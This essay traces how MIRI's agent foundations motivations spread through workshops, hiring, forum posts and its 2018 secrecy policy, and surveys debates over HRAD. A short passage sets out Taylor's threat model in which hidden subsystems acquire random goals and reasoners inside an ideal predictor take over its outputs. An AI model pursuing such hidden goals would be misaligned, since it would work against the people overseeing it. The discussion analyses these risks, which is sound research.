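The Summer Fellows Program began in 2015 as a three-week course, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. By 2019 it lasted about two weeks. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* promised "a breadth-first grounding in the MIRI perspective on AI safety", followed by several days of research with MIRI's staff. This is the clearest case of MIRI offering to teach its outlook as well as its results. Participants published a burst of forum posts at the end of the 2018 programme, and the 2019 programme ended with a writing day. Places were limited, and in 2018 MIRI rejected more than four in five applicants.

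AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which MIRI also ran with CFAR, was a series of free workshops lasting four and a half days. A MIRI staff member posting as colm told an applicant that AIRCS took place about every two months and leaned towards computer science, while the Summer Fellows Program leaned towards mathematics and suited people interested in embedded agency. AIRCS mostly supplied people for MIRI's newer engineering work, but it is still useful evidence of how conversation passes on the reasons for agent foundations research, because one participant described it publicly.

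*AIRCS Workshop* is by Arthur, whom MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) identifies as the logician Arthur Milchior. He writes that he did a paid two-day programming project for MIRI, attended a workshop in California, and heard half a week later that MIRI wouldn't take his application further for now. He had found it awkward to speak openly about his feelings in a group exercise while the same people were considering him for an internship. MIRI's recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, replied that Arthur was a very good programmer but had too little background in AI safety. Shlegeris had guessed this before the workshop, but invited him in case it worked out anyway.

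Arthur reported that Anna Salamon, who helped run the workshop, had given participants a rule against discussing AI safety with people who hadn't asked to hear about it. Salamon replied that she was describing her own caution and hadn't meant to set a rule. Arthur answered that after five intense days he couldn't remember everything perfectly. People can misunderstand a conversation just as they can misread a paper, but usually nobody finds out because there is no text to check. Salamon could correct Arthur only because he had written down what he thought she said.

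Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who joined MIRI in 2018, had a much better experience. In a comment under Arthur's post, he wrote that he had been "internalizing MIRI's goals" and looking for obstacles he could remove. He had attended eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI safety with other programmers without giving them the wrong impression of MIRI. He learned the reasons for the research mainly through conversation, though it took many repetitions, and he already worked at MIRI for much of that time.

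### Hiring by research taste

Research taste is a researcher's trained sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to require an "extremely close fit of our hires on research taste". Until its new engineering work began, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". He thought that, apart from wanting humanity to survive, most people at MIRI were probably united by a taste for getting the foundations of the universe right, and said that "many of us came in with this taste".

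If MIRI's events mostly select people who already agree with its research, they may teach less than they seem to. Suppose a hundred mathematicians read a MIRI paper, and ten of them already feel that it asks the right questions. MIRI invites those ten to a workshop along with ten others. Nobody changes their mind, and MIRI hires three of the first ten. Every new employee has now attended a workshop and believes in the research, just as if the workshop had persuaded them.

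Several researchers seem to have been interested in this work already, rather than converted to it by MIRI. When MIRI announced Fallenstein's appointment in March 2014, it noted that Fallenstein had attended four workshops, but Fallenstein had already made a significant proposal about self-trusting agents in 2012. Demski first appears in the workshop lists in April 2013. By that July, his earlier work on assigning probabilities to logical statements was one of the workshop topics, more than three years before he accepted a fellowship. Garrabrant was organising his own MIRI-style events before MIRI hired him.

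MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credited that summer's workshops and fundraiser for two new hires, Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász. Bárász had attended workshops in 2013 and 2014 and was the first author of the paper on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. The 2015 events probably helped MIRI decide whom to hire, but neither man needed an introduction to the problems.

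Even so, they may have learned something from conversation. Someone can arrive already liking puzzles about self-reference and learn only in conversation why those puzzles might matter for AI. The records show who went where, but contain little about what convinced them. To separate teaching from selection, you would have to ask all the guests, including those who never came back, what they believed before and after a workshop. In its reviews, MIRI counts applications, interns and hires, as you would expect from an organisation trying to recruit.

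Kosoy's case suggests that researchers can share a question without sharing an approach. She attended the May 2015 workshop on logical uncertainty and worked on the same problem, but with tools from complexity theory, in what MIRI called an independent line of research. MIRI said in 2019 that individual taste tended to determine its mathematical research, and that it didn't expect everyone to see the problem in the same way. A newcomer looking for "MIRI's reasons" may therefore find that they differed from one researcher to the next.

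Hiring people who already feel that the problems matter makes sense for a small group working on hard problems, and this taste may well predict who will make progress. But it has two drawbacks as a way of passing on the motivation for the research. The new colleagues' agreement is weak evidence that the reasons are good, because they were chosen for it. They also rarely ask for the missing steps in the argument, so nobody has to write them down.

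### One conversation that became a text

In February 2017 MIRI told its newsletter readers that Jessica Taylor had written up the key motivations for HRAD. Her forum post came out of a conversation with Cotton-Barratt, to whom she was trying to explain the research clearly, and a second conversation with Soares. She said she wrote it to clarify her own understanding, and that she was somewhat confused about part of the argument. She had been a research fellow at MIRI since August 2015, so the reasons were not something staff simply absorbed by working there.

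Taylor distinguishes between top-level reasoning and subsystem reasoning in an AI system. The designers understand the top-level reasoning because they built it from well-understood algorithms. The top level produces the subsystem reasoning, which the designers don't understand by default. In AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, the top level includes a search through possible moves and a method of learning from games the program plays against itself. The subsystem reasoning happens inside the neural network that suggests moves.

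Her argument concerns consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting what they will lead to. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of the world will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. If AI development continues as usual, this reasoning won't happen at the top level.
3. It will therefore happen in subsystems that nobody understands.
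4. A subsystem that reasons in this way will come with a more or less random goal, which won't match what people want.
5. Ordinary AI development will therefore lead to catastrophe.

HRAD is meant to make the second step false. If good reasoning has a simple core, theorists might find it and developers might build AI around it, so that people can see the planning. Developers would still have to give the system the right goal. This argument goes further than the simple one Dewey used later that year, because it explains how a lack of theory could leave a machine with the wrong goal. But it doesn't support studying any particular topic. Taylor acknowledged that nobody had cleanly argued for studying good reasoning through problems like decision theory rather than, say, studying how to train systems that learn a model of their surroundings. She thought the choice rested mostly on intuitions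 that were hard to argue for explicitly.

Soares corrected Taylor in the comments on a point he had already made to her in person. She had written as though the simple core would be important for making AI capable. He thought people could build a very capable system without understanding good reasoning, and that such a system would be much harder to align. If capability did require that understanding, he would worry less, presumably because nobody could then build the harder-to-align kind. Taylor suggested a weaker version, that the core has to appear somewhere in any highly capable system, whether or not its designers understand it. Soares found that plausible but said his argument didn't depend on it.

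Cotton-Barratt found the write-up helpful and doubted the first step most. He thought the first world-changing systems might reason about consequences only within limited domains, as AlphaGo does with moves on a board. On the fourth step, he had assumed that selection would push a subsystem's goal towards something reasonable, but one of Taylor's examples made him less sure. In that example, some hypotheses in Solomonoff's ideal predictor contain reasoners with their own goals, which could come to dominate its predictions.

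Another commenter said the post had helped them understand HRAD a lot better. They agreed that subsystems would become smarter than the top level, but expected the result to be a pile of hacks with no simple description. If that's right, there may be no core for theorists to find. Someone else asked for specific examples of failures, much as Dewey did a few months later.

Reading was enough for at least one person, but they read a record of two conversations, from which they learned where they disagreed. The record also let Soares publicly correct a misunderstanding that had persisted after a private conversation.

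### The comparison with mathematics

Mathematicians also rely heavily on talk. The topologist William Thurston writes in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993) that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour to present in a lecture, and hours or days to read in a paper of fifteen or twenty pages. In person, people can draw, gesture and interrupt, so they can spend their time on whatever the listener doesn't follow. A group can pass on ideas this way for years while its papers record something more formal. Newcomers who learn from the papers tend to take the formalism too literally, as some of the 2016 reviewers did when they judged MIRI's algorithms as practical tools.

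Early in his career, Thurston proved major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published them in a style that assumed a lot of unwritten shared knowledge. Within a few years people were leaving the field, partly because it had become so hard to enter. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people and tried to put his real thoughts in them. Readers ran seminars on the notes, sometimes spending three weeks on a single section, and the field grew. MIRI's forum posts and "Embedded Agency" resemble those notes more than MIRI's papers do, though Thurston's readers were mostly trained mathematicians who already had colleagues to ask.

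Thurston's essay is still a standard reference, and *Mathematical Understanding* (Jeremy Avigad, 2026) opens with a quotation from it. But *As Thurston Says* warns against drawing general conclusions from what famous mathematicians say about their work, because mathematicians disagree about it. Thurston thought that written documents came closer to conveying the life of a field in more algebraic or symbolic subjects than in geometry. Agent foundations uses a lot of formal logic, so by his account its papers should convey the field fairly well. They do convey the theorems fairly well, but not the motivation for them.

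Even in pure mathematics, people may need help to see why a problem matters. Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional space has a certain geometric structure, and other topologists took a while to see what this meant, "what it was good for, and why it was relevant". But because it was relevant to other mathematics, a topologist who learned his way of thinking could test it on her own problems. She could also enjoy the subject without claiming that it would be useful to anybody else.

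Researchers in agent foundations can test part of what they learn from each other by proving theorems, as Eisenstat did when he refuted Garrabrant's conjecture. But a proof can't settle whether the work will make advanced AI safer, because that depends on how people will build AI and on whether good reasoning has a simple core. A week of conversation can teach someone to think as MIRI's researchers do, and they may then find the claim that the work will help obvious without having learned any way to check it.

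## MIRI's 2018 decision to keep research private by default

On Thanksgiving 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private, in the same long update in which Nate Soares explained deconfusion. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), noted that AI researchers routinely post their papers online and called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research.

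Even before the policy, outsiders depended on essays, forum threads and chance meetings to learn why MIRI's research problems mattered. The policy made this harder to the extent that MIRI withheld material it would otherwise have explained.

### What the policy covered

MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy covered most of its research, including agent foundations. Most results would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and MIRI would usually release one only if it expected a specific benefit for safety. A reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors every year called this a significant change. A year earlier, the reviewer had understood that any secret research would be in addition to the existing programmes. MIRI had withheld things before, though. It kept logical induction private for a time in 2016, and the reviewer knew of a case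 from 2010.

MIRI was most secretive about the "new research directions" it had begun in 2017, which grew out of ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a neural network to reduce its errors. This works very well, but nobody designs the resulting system's inner workings. Soares and his colleagues wanted a different foundation, as widely useful as gradient descent but easier to understand and to aim at a chosen goal. They also wanted to build parts of a thinking system that people could inspect, and to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares said little more about the technical content and warned that the details wouldn't come out anytime soon.

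Agent foundations work continued alongside this, and MIRI published some of it. The rule also allowed exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), Evan Hubinger wrote that he and MIRI had agreed to make his research public by default. A commenter there explained that a project should be made public, without any bureaucracy, if everyone working on it thought it obviously should be. The policy was meant to protect researchers from pressure to publish too early. Even so, MIRI (2020) reported that it kept most of its other research private too, and that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

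The two kinds of research also shared a motivation. Soares warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by the new work. So a donor who had never understood why MIRI cared about late digits of pi now had to judge a second programme with the same motivation, without seeing any theorems.

### Why MIRI wanted privacy

Soares said he was trying to say what he believed about the policy and not necessarily why, so his list of reasons is less of an argument than it looks. The simplest reason was to save time. He thought advanced AI was a likely cause of human extinction or something comparably bad, he didn't know how much time was left, and writing up research for outsiders is slow.

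Soares also thought outsiders would gain little from MIRI's unfinished ideas, which he said were at best like Michael Faraday's journals. Faraday didn't need to promote his journals, because most practical scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations. Similarly, machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and Soares didn't think they were supposed to. He thought MIRI could wait until its ideas were much clearer before trying to interest anyone else.

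This is a good argument against spending months on exposition but a poor one for keeping the journals private, because Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had shown it only to his assistants, one of them would have had to find the equations. MIRI was betting that its own staff could do both Faraday's job and Maxwell's. Soares did leave room for sharing ideas early with a trustworthy project that came to MIRI with a strong interest in deconfusion, but people who could build on the research may not know to ask for it if they can't see it. Soares's other historical example is more worrying, because Archimedes could solve problems that we now solve with calculus, yet it took nearly two thousand years for calculus to become something that people could teach each other.

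Another worry was that MIRI's insights might help people build powerful AI before anyone could make it safe. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives the square root of 2 as a lower and an upper bound, such as 1.414 and 1.415, instead of a single rounded number, so you know how large the error can be. It doesn't make any calculation faster, so its inventors could safely tell everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how people discovered the methods that can. Soares thought a theory of alignment could turn out like either of these, and that it might take many years to find out which. He admitted that the danger is smaller if advanced AI arrives soon, since a new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, and he didn't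 want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon.

An idea can be useless today and powerful in ten years, so it is consistent to say that nobody can use your ideas yet and that they are too dangerous to share. But the worry depends on the belief that the research is relevant to real AI. If it doesn't apply to early advanced AI, as Daniel Dewey thought likely, it can't make those systems safer or help anyone build them sooner. A sceptic about agent foundations should therefore see little danger in publishing it. The secrecy made most sense to people who already accepted the reasons for the research and so had the least need to read more about them.

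Soares's best reason was that privacy helps researchers think. He reported that many at MIRI flinched away from new ideas if they hadn't worked out whether those ideas could speed up AI, and they usually hadn't, because that takes a lot of effort. MIRI tried retreats and rooms where everyone knew that ideas wouldn't be shared outside. Researchers, including Soares, said they could think more freely there. This is only their impression, and MIRI didn't compare what they produced in open and closed rooms, but people can notice this kind of thing about themselves. When Rob Bensinger shared the update on LessWrong, in *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), David Manheim commented that he recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing in public how to prevent certain threats because the discussion could give somebody ideas.

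But the need to think freely is a better reason to delay publication than to withhold it permanently. A group can develop an idea in private and decide months later whether to publish it. Soares presented this as one of the policy's benefits, since researchers could share ideas with each other first and worry later about sharing them with the world. Someone has to return to the idea to make that decision, though, and MIRI had also decided that explaining things to outsiders was a secondary priority.

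Soares gave two reasons for the decision: researchers get distracted when they keep imagining how their work will look to others, and start-up founders had told MIRI how useful they found it to work in secret for a while. Ben Pace supported this on LessWrong by quoting the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of working alone with teaching him to trust his own judgement. Soares also thought that most people worldwide whose work was motivated by AI safety were already doing some kind of outreach, and that MIRI was better at research. He argued that ideas spread quickly once they make sense, and gave Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an example. That example is weak support for a policy of writing less, because the book's ideas spread after Bostrom had explained them at length.

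### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed the policy's drawbacks and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers and to raise money. It would get less feedback from outside and give less help to other researchers. Keeping secrets would also be a social and practical nuisance. He promised to work hard on the recruitment problem and wasn't very worried about giving other researchers less help, but he expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full.

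Recruitment held up fairly well at first. MIRI reported three new research staff in 2018 and announced five more hires the next December. If all five were researchers, it nearly reached its target of ten by the end of 2019. Candidates could still meet people who knew about the private work. Buck Shlegeris wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that he did some of the secret research, handled participant intake for MIRI's workshops, and interviewed most of the engineers who applied.

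Donald Hobson raised a longer-term problem in the LessWrong discussion, arguing that many of the people who will eventually make breakthroughs aren't researchers yet. A student who might join MIRI in five years reads its existing work to find out whether she is good at this kind of thinking, and if she joins, she has already spent years thinking along the right lines. He suggested that MIRI put rough notes online once it was confident they were safe, because "any rough scraps will still be read by the dedicated". It's hard to check whether MIRI lost such people, because nobody keeps track of students who never became interested.

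MIRI had little trouble with money after the decision. Its spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to about $6 million in 2019 and just over $7.4 million in 2020. Its reserves also grew, to about $30 million by the end of 2021, thanks to large gifts of cryptocurrency. The number of donors fell by 16% in 2018, but the policy was public for less than six weeks of that year, and cryptocurrency prices had dropped since the previous December. By 2020 MIRI relied heavily on two institutions. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, while all other donors together gave about $1.1 million.

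Smaller donors had a harder time evaluating MIRI. The charity reviewer had given to MIRI for many years but stopped in 2018, mainly because of the secrecy but also because of MIRI's large budget and reserves. The reviewer agreed that some safety research might have to stay secret and didn't want to pressure anyone into publishing something dangerous to get a donation. But the reviewer argued that a group that publishes nothing may have nothing to publish, or may enjoy believing that it has exciting secrets, and that donors who accept "trust me" will sooner or later give money to a fraud. The reviewer suggested that a few major donors could read the private work and vouch for it, but MIRI hadn't told the reviewer of any such arrangement. The reviewer repeated these concerns in 2019 and still found MIRI very difficult to evaluate in 2020 and 2021.

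A researcher whose work MIRI funded replied that you can judge an organisation by its public output even if it also does other things, much as you can judge a charity by its results whatever it spends on administration. This argument holds if the public output alone is worth the whole budget. That condition was hard for MIRI to meet, because the largest part of its effort in those years went into the new directions.

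The loss of feedback is hard to measure, but the LessWrong discussion gives a small example of what outsiders can offer. Soares had written that he couldn't say precisely what he meant by "optimization". A commenter, John Maxwell, suggested that MIRI was using the word both in its usual machine learning sense, finding the highest or lowest point of a function, and for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. He thought the two had little in common, and that treating them as one might be causing some of MIRI's confusion. He may have been wrong, but he could make the suggestion only because Soares had described his confusion in public. The charity reviewer noticed something similar in 2019, when two academic philosophers criticised MIRI's decision theory. The reviewer thought their objections mostly missed the mark, but that they had shown that MIRI misunderstood some of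 the academic work it was arguing against. The reviewer suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academics.

Other researchers also risked repeating MIRI's work without knowing it. TurnTrout, a LessWrong user who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world, said it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Some duplication may be useful, though. Maxwell mentioned that NASA sometimes has three teams write the same software independently, because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. But NASA then compares the results, and nobody could do that with research that MIRI kept private.

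### What MIRI published anyway

The policy made progress in agent foundations harder to judge, as MIRI's forecasts show. At the start of 2018, Scott Garrabrant predicted how much progress the year's published work would represent in each area, and he scored the results afterwards. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 means weak to modest, and 3 means modest.

| Area | Forecast for 2018 | Score |
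|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work did no better than Garrabrant had predicted in any area, and did worse in three. But MIRI warned that more of the year's research had stayed private than he expected, so the scores weren't a good guide to its overall progress. A score of 1 could mean either that the researchers were stuck or that they hadn't published. MIRI made no forecasts for 2019 because it couldn't predict what it would disclose.

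Some results stayed unpublished because nobody finished writing them up. In the 2018 update, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of a central agent foundations problem in the 2014 agenda, how an agent can trust its successors. He clearly had no objection to releasing it. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", since he wasn't putting much time into papers. MIRI still described the paper as forthcoming when it reviewed the year, but it doesn't appear on MIRI's publication list for 2019, 2020 or 2021.

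The publication list has three items for 2019 and three for 2020 and 2021 together. These numbers are too small to show a trend, and they leave out most of what the researchers wrote, because much of it appeared as forum posts. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel tried to count papers across the whole field and found 73 technical papers from safety organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Output fell at many of the organisations, including the largest contributors. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the drop, so they decided not to compare individual organisations from year to year. So if MIRI published fewer papers in 2020, its policy may have had little to do with it.

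The agent foundations work that did come out in these years included three substantial new ideas. All of them tackle problems from "Embedded Agency".

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which he presented in forum posts in 2020, deal with the missing boundary between an agent and its world. The older theory assumes an agent, an environment and a fixed channel between them. A Cartesian frame is more like a table, where each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results. If you choose whether to carry an umbrella and it may or may not rain, the table has two rows, two columns and four worlds. You can describe the same worlds with a different table, such as by counting a whole family as one agent, so the boundary depends on how you divide up the situation. Garrabrant used this to study how a smaller agent can be part of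 a larger one.

Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong, like the agent in "Embedded Agency" whose beliefs about a fair coin never settle. Kosoy and Appel allow a hypothesis to cover only part of the world. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other digits open. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case among the possibilities left open. It can learn and use the pattern without a correct description of everything else.

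The third idea is Garrabrant's 2021 theory of finite factored sets, which offers a way to infer the order of events. You can often describe every possible outcome by a few independent factors, such as the results of two coin tosses. How the first coin landed depends on one factor, while whether the coins match depends on both. Garrabrant counts the first coin as earlier than the match because the factors it depends on are among those that the match depends on. Researchers usually represent cause and effect with a diagram of arrows between variables, but his method doesn't start from one.

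MIRI's researchers kept explaining older results publicly under the policy. In 2020 Garrabrant and Abram Demski added several sections to "Embedded Agency". That same year, four years after the logical induction theorem, Demski published a long dialogue called "Radical Probabilism". He said the dialogue could be seen as merely an explanation of logical induction, but he thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective.

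### The failure of the new directions

Until the end of 2020, outsiders could follow the new research directions only through MIRI's brief progress reports. MIRI described the progress in 2018 as "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 it still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Some staff left, some changed projects, and some tried to rescue the work.

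He didn't know why it had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried out the idea badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. He also felt the work was moving too slowly for the time available. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, which may be one reason MIRI gave no technical account of what it had tried.

Blaming the secrecy for the failure would be unfair, because the project was extremely ambitious and most attempts to replace the basic method of a successful field would fail even if the research were public. But Soares had expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably, and there is no sign that it sped it up enough to matter.

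The failure also confused people about agent foundations. The charity reviewer's first note on the announcement described the abandoned project as agent foundations work. Another reader thought MIRI was giving up on its approach to the subject, and a MIRI employee had to explain that it was cutting back the new directions and continuing with embedded agency. People who had never seen the secret project could not easily tell how it differed from the public one.

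In a comment under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee gave a similar verdict in retrospect. He called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He thought a many-person research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He described the push only as a speculative idea that had a chance of being amazing, and he may have meant either the last stage of the new directions or a later attempt.

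### Secrecy between colleagues

Some of MIRI's secrecy also applied inside the organisation. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor wrote that fear had kept her from saying much publicly about her time as a researcher there. She left in 2017, so her account concerns the period before the announcement. Commenters disagreed about a rule that kept researchers from finding out which secret projects existed. One thought it was reasonable if the secrets were real, and noted that people at some intelligence agencies may not even admit that they work there. Another said that such rules are needed before there is a dangerous secret, because waiting may be too late. A third agreed that colleagues might have to keep some things from each other, but found this rule strange. A former colleague of Taylor's replied to other parts of her account, and recalled that the two had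 regularly misunderstood each other in conversation.

People had mostly explained the motivation for agent foundations research in conversation. If MIRI's researchers couldn't freely ask each other what they were working on, then even insiders had fewer chances to hear those explanations. It is unclear how much fewer, because the people who were there remember it differently.

MIRI doesn't seem to have formally ended the policy, which faded as the research did. By 2022 Soares and Yudkowsky were no longer concentrating on alignment research, and an employee said that MIRI was making a push to share more of its thinking. Among other things, it released an essay that Yudkowsky had drafted in 2017. Staff had wanted to publish it for years but never produced a revision they were happy with, so they posted the draft almost unedited. The employee who commented on the 2025 fundraiser said MIRI had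 adopted the closed-by-default stance "years ago", but didn't say whether it still applied.

### What the policy changed

Soares wrote in a footnote to the 2018 update that he and MIRI's other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing and why. The inconvenience to readers might therefore not be new, he added, but MIRI had now stopped making explanation a priority. This seems about right, since the 2016 reviewers had struggled to find the motivation for the research even when MIRI was publishing freely. MIRI's best explanation, "Embedded Agency", came out a few weeks before the announcement and was improved afterwards.

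A LessWrong commenter defended the policy in 2019. They had spent a long time trying to understand MIRI's earlier work, and thought most of that effort had been wasted. Then Garrabrant and Demski made some progress and explained it in a way the commenter felt they more or less understood. The commenter therefore didn't mind if MIRI went quiet for another three or four years, as long as it produced a good explanation at the end. They also doubted that secrecy had much reduced scrutiny of MIRI's work, because hardly anyone had checked it closely before. But they thought the secrecy was bad for public discussion, and hoped MIRI would write up a few clear results in the meantime, such as Soares's solution to the problem of trusting successors.

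The policy reduced contact less than one might expect. MIRI ran as many workshops for computer scientists in 2019 as in 2018, and the pandemic probably did more than the policy to stop people meeting in 2020. Independent researchers with similar interests lost the most. Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to collaborate with them, called this a real drawback, and suggested that they consider joining MIRI.

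More seriously, outsiders lost evidence about whether MIRI's reasons were good. People who can't follow a researcher's intuitions can still judge them by the results they produce, and logical induction had already won MIRI a larger grant in this way. After 2018, MIRI kept most of its results private, including the details of its most expensive failure. Someone looking for an alternative to gradient descent today can't find out what MIRI tried or check which of Soares's three possible explanations is correct.

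## Outsiders' attempts to state the case from public writing

By 2020 there was plenty of public writing about why MIRI did this research. Jessica Taylor had written up the motivations, Daniel Dewey had published his doubts, Soares had answered them, and "Embedded Agency" had been out for more than a year. In June 2020 Issa Rice, an outside researcher, went through these debates to work out the case for HRAD. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), Rice reported that it wasn't even clear what the two sides disagreed about.

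Rice therefore described three possible "worlds", each consisting of an argument that might be MIRI's real reason for the research, the objections to that argument, and the premise that would settle the matter. Rice looked for quotations suggesting that people at MIRI held each argument, but did not say whether the arguments were right. All three support the strong claim that HRAD is the most important technical work in alignment and that neglecting it would probably be disastrous. Rice left aside the milder claim that the research is interesting and adds something.

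This is a good test of the written record because people who knew the work could then correct Rice's answer in public. The test is imperfect, though, because Rohin Shah, one of HRAD's main critics, had commented on a draft, and Rice is a single careful reader who may not be typical.

### Momentum and fitness

Much of the debate that Rice was summarising began in September 2018, when Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave the name "realism about rationality" to an outlook he had noticed around MIRI. He explained it by comparing momentum, which physicists can define with an exact equation and prove things about, with fitness, which biologists rely on just as heavily but cannot define so simply. They have no simple equation for the fitness of a particular fox, and would have to describe its whole body, genes and surroundings.

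A realist about rationality thinks that good reasoning resembles momentum, and finds it natural that there should be a simple, powerful theory of intelligence and an ideal way to make decisions. Ngo didn't share this outlook, and he thought this was closely tied to his doubts about agent foundations. He pointed out that intelligence is messy in people, animals and neural networks, though he said he was mainly explaining his position, not trying to prove it.

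One commenter supported him with an example from computer science. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps and needs only a very short program. A method that takes about n^2.8 steps is more complicated, and one that takes about n^2.4 is far more complicated still. If better algorithms are usually messier, a very good reasoner may be very messy. Another commenter replied, in effect, that a complete explanation of how birds fly would be extremely complex, but people have built machines that are simpler than a bird, fly faster and carry more. Both commenters could be right, in which case a simple, understandable AI would be possible, but developers might have to accept worse performance to get it.

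Abram Demski was the sort of person Ngo had in mind, but he didn't recognise himself in the description. "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world," he wrote in 2018. He did this research because he was still confused about agency, and AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were so confused. He later called Ngo's essay a straw man of the view it criticised. He thought reasoning was probably more like fitness than momentum, and that this made little difference. Biologists can't calculate a fox's fitness, but they still want the theory of evolution because it explains why animals resemble each other.

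### Shah's objection about levels

Shah had thought that the best argument for MIRI's work was realism, the view that a theory of reasoning could be as exact as physics. He thought such a theory might transform both the safety and the abilities of AI, which would also explain MIRI's secrecy. He asked for an argument that didn't depend on realism. Demski answered that he, too, doubted the theory would be ready in time to affect real AI systems. But he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without it, so he worked on the assumption that it would be ready. He also thought he was best placed to help in that case.

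This motivation is clear, and its most important premise is that the alternatives are nearly hopeless. Studying decision theory won't convince a reader who doesn't already believe that premise.

Shah then restated his doubt without the word "realism". People build complicated things in layers, and each layer relies on the ones below it. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can assume that the computer will add the numbers correctly. In C, she has to remember that a sum can be too large for the space reserved for it. A search engine is built on many layers, and its designers can ignore the lower ones only because those almost never fail.

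Vaguer theories can support conclusions close to them. The theory of evolution suggests that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective, because resistant bacteria survive and multiply. That conclusion is close to the theory in that you can explain it entirely in terms of evolution, whereas you can't explain a search engine entirely in terms of logic gates. Errors also accumulate as you add levels. If conclusions hold 80% of the time at each level, and the errors are independent, something three levels up will work only about half the time.

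Shah's case against MIRI's theories, which he held with "weak confidence", had three premises:

1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build anything two or more levels above it.
2. Real advanced AI will be at least two levels above MIRI's theories. The theories would have to change machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce the AI.
3. MIRI's theories will always be imprecise in this sense.

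Shah was more hopeful about other, equally imprecise safety concepts because they are directly about machine learning systems and only have to work one level up.

Demski answered with an example from computer security, where experts don't usually need an exact model of the attacker. They look for a safety argument that depends on few assumptions, each very likely. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that a vague theory of reasoning makes it hard even to state them. Another commenter said that people have founded successful governments on theories of liberty and run better companies because of theories of management, though these theories are far less exact than physics. Shah counted these as examples of building one level up.

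A more promising reply is that you can build on an imperfect theory if you know how imperfect it is. A computer keeps working after some of its transistors fail because its designers allowed for failures. David Manheim made a similar point about economics in a comment on Rice's post. Economists know that their model of people as perfectly rational is wrong, but they can partly estimate how wrong, so they can use it to analyse whole markets. Behavioural economists describe people more accurately, but nobody can say how the remaining errors add up across a market. Shah agreed that known margins of error would make it easier to build further levels. But he would be surprised if a theory of reasoning had margins narrow enough to be useful, since most theories of why neural networks work on new data don't.

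Shah and Demski agreed that they disagreed about whether any theory of rationality could be precise enough to build many levels on. Shah guessed that none could and thought Demski would guess the opposite. Demski said he might respond in more detail later, and another reader eventually asked whether he had done so anywhere.

### Rice's three cases

Rice used Shah's idea to define a precise theory as one that still works two or more levels up, and an imprecise theory as one that works at most one level up. This makes Shah's first premise true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on how many levels there are and whether anyone can find a precise theory.

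Rice also borrowed a distinction from Demski between building an agent and predicting one. To build an agent, you need to understand at least one agent well, but prediction requires being able to understand any agent, including a neural network whose workings nobody designed. Similarly, a theory of bridges might let you design one bridge you would trust with your life, but not tell what load any existing bridge will bear, including one that strangers built from scrap.

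| Case | What the research should produce | The case fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about topics such as counterfactuals and logical uncertainty, with or without a precise theory | An imprecise theory doesn't help to align AI |
| Building | A theory precise enough to build an agent from scratch | No such theory exists, or it exists but doesn't help to align AI |
| Prediction | A precise theory of how any given agent will behave | No such theory exists |

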